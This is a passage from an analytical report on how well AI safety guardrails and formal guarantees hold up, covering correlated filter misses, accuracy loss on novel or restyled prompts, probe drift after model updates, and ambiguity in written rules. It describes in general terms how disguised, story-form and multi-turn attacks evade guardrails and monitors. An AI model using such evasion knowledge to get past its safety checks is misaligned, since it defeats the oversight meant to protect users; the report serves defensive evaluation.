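When the shared weakness applies, the proof assumes the worst case, in which every filter fails. Otherwise, it multiplies the filters' miss rates. A developer who can show only that γ is at most 2 percent therefore can't use this bound to certify a total miss rate below 1 percent, however good the individual filters are. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the only guarantee is that the filters together miss no more than the best single filter, which misses 10 percent in the example.

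For two filters, Eslamimehr also gives an exact formula. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, they both miss with probability

ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

Two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 1 percent if their misses were independent, but 3.7 percent if their misses had a correlation of 0.3. Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate γ and these correlations through red-teaming before releasing a system. Even a good estimate becomes inaccurate once attackers discover a weakness that the filters share.

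The remedy is to use filters that fail for different reasons, such as filters from different companies or filters trained on different data. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, a probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate filter's scores than the scores of two separate filters did with each other, and combining the probe with a filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. But the probe and the filters were trained on the same kind of data, so a gap in the constitution could still affect them all.

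Layers multiply protection in this way only if each can block an attack by itself. In Anthropic's final design, the second filter never receives an exchange that the probe classifies as harmless, so an attack succeeds if it gets past either stage. If the probe missed 1 percent of attacks and the second filter missed 5 percent of the rest, the system would miss 5.95 percent, not 0.05 percent. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, and it sends the second filter about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses.

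## How guardrails perform on inputs they were not trained for

Researchers have measured how much accuracy guardrails lose when customers write in new ways, attackers try new methods, or a company replaces the model whose activations a probe reads. The losses range from negligible to almost total.

### Ten guardrails on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guardrails from Alibaba, IBM, Google, Meta and other organisations on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published datasets and 145 were new. The published prompts tend to state a harmful request openly, while many of the new ones present it as ordinary business or academic work.

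Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3 percent. It judged 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. The overall figure is the average of these two, weighted by the number of prompts:

(1,300 × 91.0 + 145 × 33.8) / 1,445 = 85.3.

Nine in ten prompts were public, so the new prompts hardly affect the overall score. With equal numbers of public and new prompts, the same guardrail would have scored 62.4 percent.

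The table shows six of the guardrails. The last column covers the harmless prompts from both sets.

| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Loss in points | Harmless prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
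| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

Young suggests that companies expecting new attacks might do better with Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which lost only 6.5 points. But its score was already low, and random guessing would show no drop at all, scoring about 50 percent on both sets. A company that used this guardrail would get wrong or unusable verdicts on a third of harmless prompts. In about 11 percent of its responses, the guardrail answered the prompt instead of judging it, sometimes producing the harmful content it should have blocked. Ordinary code can contain that failure by refusing any request for which the guardrail doesn't return a valid verdict.

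The size of the losses depends partly on the mix of harmless and harmful prompts in each set. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that approved everything would therefore score 38 percent on the public set and 7 percent on the new set, losing 31 points without any change in its behaviour.

The published totals allow a rough correction for the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but only between 29 and 36 percent of the harmful new ones, so it did get worse at detecting harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in mix. Its main problem is that it misses most harmful prompts, whether public or new.

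Sampling error can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop either. With 145 prompts, the 95 percent interval around its score runs from about 26 to 42 percent, far below 91 percent. But the new set is too small to rank the guardrails that scored between 42 and 51 percent. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) criticise safety research in general for relying on test sets of this size in *Position*. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent.

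The cause of the drop is less certain. Young suspects contamination, meaning that the developers' training data included the public test prompts, but acknowledges that the study doesn't prove it. Beyer and colleagues show that this kind of leakage makes a model look more robust than it is. But the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones, and their author chose styles of attack that seemed likely to work, so even a guardrail never trained on the public prompts might do worse on the new ones. Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the same open style as the public ones would help separate the two explanations. If it scored 91 percent on those too, memorisation would not explain the drop.

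Young also tested five of the guardrails with different versions of the template that tells the model how to give its verdict. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by one percentage point across seven templates, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five but lost the most accuracy on new prompts, so stability across templates does not show that a guardrail will generalise well.

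A fifth of the prompts (291) got past at least seven of the ten guardrails, so a company that combined several of these guardrails would gain little protection against those prompts.

### Changes of style, language and rule

A message can also change its form without changing its meaning. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 language model answers, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite them as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. People then labelled the rewritten answers, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99 percent of the time.

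Three of the four neural guardrails missed more harmful answers when the answers were rewritten as stories. The miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent for a classifier from the HarmBench project, from 50 to 70 percent for ShieldGemma, and from 2 to 12 percent for WildGuard. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer, but it wrongly flagged 18 percent of the harmless answers, up from 12. Reformatting the answers as bullet points made all four guardrails slightly more accurate.

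With 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's increase means that it missed six answers instead of one. HarmBench's classifier missed 18 instead of 6, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nobody had designed the stories to deceive a guardrail. A shop could see the same effect if it tested its judge model on terse complaints and then used it on customers' long stories about a coat.

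There is less evidence on languages other than English. Young tested only English prompts, but notes that earlier studies found guardrails consistently less accurate on other languages. Beyer and colleagues add that developers train and evaluate most judge models on English. A company therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured in English will hold for its Portuguese-speaking customers.

Sometimes the policy changes while the messages stay the same. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models by giving them new information about a case or a different definition of what counts as safe. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with their existing safety standard. This limits one attraction of neural guardrails, the supposed ability to change the policy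 by rewriting a paragraph. If a pharmacy's chatbot has to discuss lethal doses with pharmacists, explaining this in the judge's instructions may not stop the refusals.

### From short prompts to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a shift in prompt length that Google DeepMind faced when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. The harmless long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

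The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, those tokens make up one part in 9,000 of the average and barely change it. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, performed nearly as badly.

| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
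|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

A probe could instead use only the highest-scoring token, so that harmless text can't dilute the signal. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens then has 900,000 chances to set off a false alarm. One design of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, the sliding-window probe in the table, which uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

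Adding long prompts to the training data also cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9 to 1.3 percent, but training cost 22 times as much. The sliding-window probe does nearly as well after training on short prompts alone.

Neither remedy helped as much against multi-turn attacks, conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. The probes' training data included such conversations, yet the sliding-window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, missed 13.5 percent, but it flagged 19.7 percent of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11.5 percent for the probe.

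The best overall results came from letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower total error than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. All the comparisons depend on how Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a company with other priorities might prefer another filter.

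### Predicting a guardrail's mistakes

Companies often promise not to read their customers' messages, so they can't check a guardrail's verdicts by hand. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tested whether a second model could predict which verdicts are wrong. They used 12 of 13 datasets of attacks and harmless messages to prepare this model, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset.

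The three guardrails in the study averaged 58, 68 and 69 percent accuracy across the datasets, and missed between 46 and 59 percent of the messages they should have flagged. The best evaluators used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with an instruction and ten examples, and correctly predicted whether a guardrail's verdict was right in 84, 79 and 83 percent of cases respectively.

A guardrail has only two verdicts, so predicting that "harmless" is wrong amounts to classifying the message as harmful. An evaluator that correctly judges 84 percent of verdicts can therefore serve as a guardrail with 84 percent accuracy. The experiment mainly shows that GPT-5.4 classifies unfamiliar messages better than three smaller guardrails do, and a company that could afford to run it on every message could use it as the guardrail. The gains were also uneven. For Qwen3Guard, the evaluator with the best average improved on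 the guardrail's own accuracy in only 6 of the 13 datasets.

Cheaper evaluators may still help decide which verdicts need review. Faulkner and colleagues also trained smaller models to estimate the probability that a verdict is right, then ranked the verdicts by this estimate. With the best rankings, a company could accept the top 24 to 36 percent of verdicts, and at most 10 percent of those accepted would be wrong.

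But the researchers used the right answers to find that cut-off, and a company that can't read the messages doesn't have those answers. The estimated probabilities are a poor substitute because, even for the best evaluator, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend their method for sending doubtful verdicts to a stronger check, and advise against using it to estimate a guardrail's accuracy.

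### New attacks

Error rates rise further when someone aims an attack at the guardrail. Eiras and colleagues tested four guardrails, of which WildGuard was the most accurate on ordinary answers, but it classified every harmful answer as safe under two of their three attacks. The sliding-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6 percent of plain attacks. On red-teaming prompts that a language model had written in a single pass, the probe missed 42.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7 percent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. This is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

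### A new model under an old probe

A probe can also fail when the messages have not changed, because its weights apply to the activations of one model. If the company updates that model, the same message produces different activations and therefore a different score.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for several kinds of unsafe content before and after common model updates. The probes largely kept working when the model was compressed by storing its numbers less precisely, but further training often made them unreliable. Probes for private personal information degraded the most.

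Duan judged the probes mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But a guardrail also needs a threshold, and AUROC does not depend on where it is set. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1 percent of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15 percent of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC does not change, because the harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount.

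Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real updates. They trained probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version. Their 18 comparisons covered 16 updates to publicly available models.

In the first nine comparisons, the earlier version was a base model, one that developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled in eight of the nine. In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, even though the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.006.

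The other nine comparisons are closer to practice because they mostly involve models that already follow instructions, and a company is unlikely to build its product on a base model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in two of the nine and fell by more than half in one. Four of the nine replaced a released chat model with its successor, as a company might. Of these four, the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 more than doubled the false alarms, although the input format also changed. After the change from the first to the second version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe almost stopped raising false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent.

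That last failure is the most dangerous, because users don't complain when a filter becomes too lenient. AUROC would not have revealed it either, since it fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 probes had become unreliable by Duan's criteria, which are a fall of at least 0.05 or a value below 0.70.

Training a model to be safer can disturb its guardrail more than other training does. Shire and Kim trained two copies of a Mistral model for 25 steps, one on general instructions and the other on safety data, and measured probes at different layers. In the worst layer, the false-alarm rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the scores that the probe treats as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once.

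Developers can detect and repair much of this with little effort. They can run a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many score above the threshold. If the rate has changed, they can use the new scores to choose a new threshold. Doing so brought the false-alarm rate to within about 2 percent of its target in all nine of the first comparisons and required no new labels.

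However, a new threshold doesn't restore the share of attacks caught. After the worst Mistral update, the old threshold caught 79.1 percent of harmful prompts because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. The new threshold caught 35.1 percent, slightly less than the 39.6 percent caught before the update. Developers still have to test the updated model on harmful prompts to know their miss rate.

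Duan proposes a different repair, translating the new model's activations back into the form the old probe was trained on. In Shire and Kim's tests, this preserved AUROC but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target. They tested only models of up to nine billion parameters, and they assume that a company updates its model without retesting the probe.

### What retraining repaired

Retraining worked best against changes that developers could reproduce in advance. Google's researchers could generate as many long prompts as they needed, and an attention probe trained on them stopped missing long attacks. A company that updates its own model has both versions and can retrain the probe before release. Shire and Kim report that in Duan's experiments, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98 percent of the AUROC that the old ones had lost. The company has to retrain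 the probe again after each update that involves further training of the model.

Some attacks still succeeded after retraining. The Gemini probes were trained on examples of multi-turn attacks but still missed many new ones. Red-teamers also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's rebuilt filters, though it took them longer.

Young's study didn't retrain the guardrails that failed on its new prompts, so it is unclear how much retraining would have helped. Training Qwen3Guard on those 145 prompts would probably raise its score on them, but testers would then need another new set to find out whether it had learned to recognise disguised requests in general or only the disguises in its training data.

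## Whether safety rules can be stated without ambiguity

Young could count a guardrail's mistakes because the test prompts were already labelled harmful or harmless. A proof needs a precise rule that determines whether behaviour is allowed in every case. Companies write most of their safety rules in ordinary language, and supporters and critics of formal guarantees disagree about whether such rules can be translated into logic without changing their meaning.

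### Unclear requests and unclear rules

Suppose a chatbot receives the message "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks." Vassilev points out that the user could be asking for a history of past break-ins, an academic discussion of cryptography, or instructions for an attack.

A rule against helping people attack banks is clear enough here, but the guardrail lacks a fact about the user. It can ask what the user is working on, check earlier messages, or give only the history, which is harmless under all three readings. But attackers can lie when asked, and they can create the uncertainty on purpose by presenting a harmful request as fiction or professional role-play. Vassilev therefore considers ambiguity the main weak point of guardrails, separately from his theorem about finite sets of rules.

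If the rule itself is ambiguous, as in the example of the member's $2,000 sofa, more facts about the user don't help.

### One returns policy, several formulas

Suppose a shop's website says "Unused items may be returned within 30 days." To translate this into logic, an engineer has to decide when the 30 days begin. Let *p* be the day of purchase, *d* the day of delivery and *r* the day the customer posts the item back. Two possible translations are:

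- **A:** allow the return if and only if the item is unused and *r* − *p* ≤ 30;
- **B:** allow the return if and only if the item is unused and *r* − *d* ≤ 30.

A solver can search for a customer whom A and B treat differently, such as one who bought a coat on 1 March, received it on 11 March and posted it back unused on 5 April. That is 35 days after purchase and 25 days after delivery, so A refuses the return and B allows it.

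An engineer could write code for either formula and prove that the code satisfies it, but at most one of the formulas is what the owner meant. Perhaps neither is, because the owner may never have thought about online orders.

The sentence has other gaps. Trying the coat on may or may not count as using it. The deadline could apply to the day the customer posts the parcel or the day the shop receives it. With the choice between purchase and delivery, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 formulas. The sentence also permits returns of unused items without forbidding returns of used ones, whereas A and B forbid them.

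Which formula is safer to enforce depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. A is stricter because delivery never comes before purchase, so A allows nothing that B forbids. Enforcing A protects the shop from refunds it doesn't owe, but if the law gives customers 30 days from delivery, the shop breaks the law by refusing the coat.

### How often written rules leave the verdict open

Developers train models to follow long documents of principles and rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for gaps in these documents in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, someone wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely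 halve IT costs.

Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models.

These totals don't measure ambiguity by themselves, because the twelve models came from four companies with different rules and the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. A more direct test used five OpenAI models, which OpenAI trains to follow one published document, its Model Spec. Three judge models assessed each answer against the document. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

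| 1,000 scenarios from each group | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the last column as a sign of faults in the document, because if five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. But the models may just have answered badly. Even in the bottom row, at least one answer passed in about 95 percent of scenarios, so the document seldom ruled out everything the models tried.

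Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and traced several problems to the text:

- **Contradiction.** The document tells models to assume good intentions and also to avoid giving out risky information. When a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, answering breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other.
- **Vague terms.** Models should take "an objective point of view". Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market, and both failed.
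- **Too little detail.** Asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some offered nothing else, but all passed.

The judges also disagreed with each other. The three judges flagged 48.1, 35.5 and 36.5 percent of 5,000 answers as problematic, and pairs of judges agreed about 72 percent of the time on average. If each judge had flagged 40 percent of answers at random, they would have agreed 52 percent of the time. The observed agreement is 42 percent of the way from that chance level to full agreement, a kappa of 0.42.

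In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet, given the same facts and the same text, judged that leaving out two established theories violated the accuracy requirement.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may apply the document more consistently, but any contradiction in the document would remain.

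*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreement about individual rules. The study adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, and asked five judge models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85 percent.

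Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the rules were adapted. Anthropic wrote them for comparing two answers, as in "choose the response that most supports" equality, and the researchers turned them into requirements that every answer must meet. A bread recipe neither supports nor opposes equality, so judges can reasonably differ about whether it complies.

Courts resolve ambiguity in laws partly through accepted methods of interpretation. The researchers borrowed 12 of these, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. For the five rules that divided the judges most, telling all the judges to use the same method usually reduced disagreement, though some methods didn't help with some rules.

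The researchers also had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement between the 12 methods. They measured disagreement from 0 (all verdicts agree) to 1 (verdicts split evenly). One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. After the model changed this to a requirement that answers not "promote or condone" them, average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But the bread recipe clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, which may be why disagreement fell. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. For example, the shop could end all disagreement about its returns policy by refusing every return.

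### Translating a policy into logic

AWS sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported that it "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the figure and describes four steps:

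1. A language model translates the policy, passage by passage, into variables and rules, such as "if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, no refund is due".
2. People who know the policy can review these rules, correct them and test them on examples.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion.
4. A solver compares the translations. It approves the answer only if all three agree and the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

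An and colleagues tested the system on 563 questions with answers, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved an answer ten times. They define soundness as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 percent. This is a measured rate on one dataset, unlike soundness in the logical sense.

The definition also favours a system that rarely approves answers, and one that approved none would score 100 percent. Only 1.8 percent of the 558 decisions about incorrect answers were approvals, but 5.6 percent of the 179 approvals were wrong. The second figure is the one that matters to a customer who has just received an approved answer.

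The system approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 percent. Across correct and incorrect answers, it withheld approval in 89 percent of decisions. Three language models acting as judges, who all had to agree, approved 32.4 percent of the correct answers but made 30 wrong approvals, compared with the system's ten.

An and colleagues accept this trade-off because a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent, as measured by the system itself.

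Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in the main test, because the second step is optional. In a case study, people spent several hours correcting the translation of the airline Ryanair's refund policy. After the corrections, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect answers, down from two. That result is still consistent with a system that approves 15 percent of incorrect answers, and the reviewers had held back only about a third of the test cases while making corrections.

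The review also found that the refund policy was ambiguous in a way only the airline could clarify. Passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight.

The people who confirm a formal rule can also misread it. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to rules about access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent when they had readable summaries of what the rules allowed.

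A language model's translation of a rule into logic is not guaranteed to be correct. The model may leave out a clause or invent one, according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose an automatic check, which they tried on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This can catch slips, but it may miss a misreading. If a rule says "within 30 days" and the model assumes that the period runs from purchase, it may write "within 30 days of purchase" in the English version, and the formulas will match.

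### Finding the disputed cases

Supporters of formal methods reply that translation exposes ambiguity before a system is used. The AWS guardrail does this for individual answers. When its translations of an answer differ, it shows the user a situation in which one translation is true and the other is false.

One example in *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes several formulas for this rule. The most lenient accepts any valid credentials, such as a password-like key. A stricter one requires both computers to prove their identity with certificates. Two formulas are stricter still, with one also requiring a signed permission to make payments and the other an approved network address.

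A solver orders the formulas from strict to lenient. At each step towards a more lenient formula, a language model checks whether the extra cases that formula allows would still satisfy the English sentence. The search stops at the most lenient formulas that pass this check, and these are safe to enforce. A second search, in the other direction, finds the strictest formulas that follow from the sentence, and customers can rely on these. The cases between the two form the *ambiguity residue*, which the method writes out as a formula.

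Suppose the language model accepts that A is strict enough for the returns policy and that B is an outer limit on what the policy allows. The residue is every unused item that a customer posts back more than 30 days after purchase but no more than 30 days after delivery. The shop's owner can settle these cases by answering one question about the coat, without reading any logic. The result is less helpful if the list of formulas is poor. Without B, for example, the residue could include every return that A refuses, even of worn-out shoes.

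Acar and Goldweber prove that the formula chosen for enforcement is never too lenient if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. Developers can check that condition only by measurement. In 20 cases experts assessed, the chosen formula was always strict enough, while picking the most common translation failed in five. In another 152 cases, the researchers confirmed that three choices were too lenient. There may be more, because they checked by hand only the choices a judge model had flagged.

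### Harm, deception and other hard words

Critics of formalisation say that concepts such as harm and deception lose their content when they are translated into formal rules. A milder example is the rule "respond as soon as possible", which *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, lists among the rules that are hard to check. An engineer could replace it with "respond within five seconds", which is precise but allows a system that could answer in one second to take five.

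The vagueness may also be deliberate. He, Nadeem and colleagues note that lawmakers sometimes choose broad wording because they can't foresee every situation. A ban on "harm" can cover harms that nobody thought to list. They add that courts and agencies exist to limit how such wording is interpreted, and that AI developers have no equivalent.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, try to make moral principles checkable by code. They want developers to use formal properties both throughout a model's training and when it acts. Their demonstration program receives a list of possible actions, each with yes-or-no labels such as "deliberate lie" or "endangers human life". Each principle has a priority. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ and chooses the one with fewer violations. If they don't differ at any priority, it reports that it can't decide.

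In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is, and telling the truth would endanger that person's life. The rule to protect life has priority 100 and the rule to be truthful has priority 50, so the program lies without needing a separate exception for attackers.

Some of the paper's principles translate well into invariants:

- A person must authorise a dangerous action before the system takes it.
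- After detecting a threat to life, the system must provide help within a fixed number of steps.
- Only authenticated teachers may change the priorities.
- Untrusted input must never change the specification.

Code can check rules about approvals, logins and numbers of steps, because software can record them. Someone still has to define "dangerous" where a rule uses the word, but a company can do that by listing the tools it considers dangerous.

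A rule against manipulation is harder to state without ambiguity. In another example, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let her decide. The program picks the second action because the first is labelled "manipulates". Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program can't check whether that label fits the real conversation. If a trained model supplies the label, the program inherits that model's errors.

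Correct labels can still omit relevant information, such as how many people are at risk. Suppose a lie would endanger one person and the truth would endanger a thousand. Both actions get the label "endangers human life", so if their other labels also match, truthfulness is the tiebreaker and the program tells the truth. Drechsler and Plump suggest that later versions could account for the size of a risk.

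The same program also supports the case for formalisation. Its sample table gives protection of life the highest priority, but makes non-discrimination a strict rule, and strict rules come before all priorities. The program therefore ranks an action that endangers a life above one that discriminates. A reader can find this in the table and object before anyone uses the system. A plain-English document that called life the highest value and discrimination strictly forbidden could hide the conflict until a real case arose. Drechsler and Plump present the ordering only as an illustration, and they say that formalisation exposes disagreements about values but can't settle them.

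Code could enforce about three-quarters of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined, so many rules for agents avoid these difficulties. For the others, a company can often prove that its system follows a narrower rule. Instead of "don't deceive customers", a shop could require every price its chatbot quotes to match the price in its database. An engineer can prove that the code enforces this, which would prevent the chatbot from quoting wrong prices, but it could still deceive a customer by leaving out the delivery charge.

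## What a proof is worth when the world differs from its model

Even an unambiguous rule doesn't guarantee protection if the proof behind it assumes something false. A change in the world can make a premise false. The theorem is still true, because it only states what follows from its premises, but it no longer guarantees what the real system will do.

The following-distance rule for self-driving cars depends heavily on one such premise. In the earlier example, both cars travelled at 30 m/s and the rear car needed a gap of about 79 m, assuming that it could brake at 4 m/s². Suppose its brakes have worn down and now manage only 3 m/s². To stop from 31 m/s, its speed at the end of the reaction time, the car needs 31²/(2 × 3), or about 160 m, instead of 120 m. The required gap is therefore

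15.25 + 160.2 − 56.25 ≈ 119 m.

If the software still assumes 4 m/s², it keeps a gap of 79 m, which is 40 m too short. In the worst case Mobileye designed the rule for, the car hits the stopped car ahead at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this car, because it covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s² or more.

### How sensitive the driving rules are

Real braking varies far more than this. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the required gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), a rear car that can brake at 0.6 g needs about 40 m. At 0.3 g it needs 100 m, at 0.1 g it needs 338 m, and at 0.05 g, as on ice, it needs 695 m. Across all the combinations they considered, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 m.

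A car's braking can weaken when its brakes are hot or wet, or when it is going downhill or around a bend, where the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Two cars can also have different grip on the same stretch of road. The front car might brake on cleared tracks in the snow while the rear car's tyres are on ice beside them. Hasuo lists the braking rates among the rule's static parameters, which stay the same throughout a scenario. Koopman and colleagues find that safety is especially hard to guarantee when these rates change during a single stop.

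Koopman and colleagues also found cases that the original formula doesn't handle. The argument for the formula relied on the front car braking harder than the rear one. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, with the other numbers as before. The formula then gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well behind the front one. But the rear car is still speeding up when the front car starts to brake, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 m to avoid a collision while both are moving. They added a second formula for such cases.

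Applying the rule also requires knowing where the other car is and how fast it is going. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if every road user stays within the assumed limits and nothing else on the car fails, only sensing failures can lead to an accident. This usefully narrows the problem, but sensing is the part of the car that relies most on neural networks. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes two such failures. If the car misses an obstacle, it may not slow down enough, and if it detects one that isn't there, it may make an emergency stop. The paper adds that researchers haven't sufficiently studied how such errors relate to collisions.

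Measurement errors can also make the gap between cars too short. If the front car is travelling at 27 m/s but the sensors report 30, the rear car keeps 79 m when it needs about 90. In slower traffic, reading 7 m/s as 10 would make the gap only about 3 m too short. The same 3 m/s error is therefore much more dangerous on a motorway, which is why *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) concludes that no universal threshold separates safe speed errors from critical ones.

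### A rule-based guard on unfamiliar hazards

When a hazard looks unfamiliar, the physics of stopping stays the same, but the car may fail to recognise the hazard. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this kind of shift with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each pair shares the same road and traffic. One route presents a familiar hazard, and the other changes only the hazard's appearance, layout or behaviour. For example, an animal rather than a pedestrian might cross the road, or a construction site might lack its warning sign. Because everything else is equal, a worse result on the second route can be attributed to the change.

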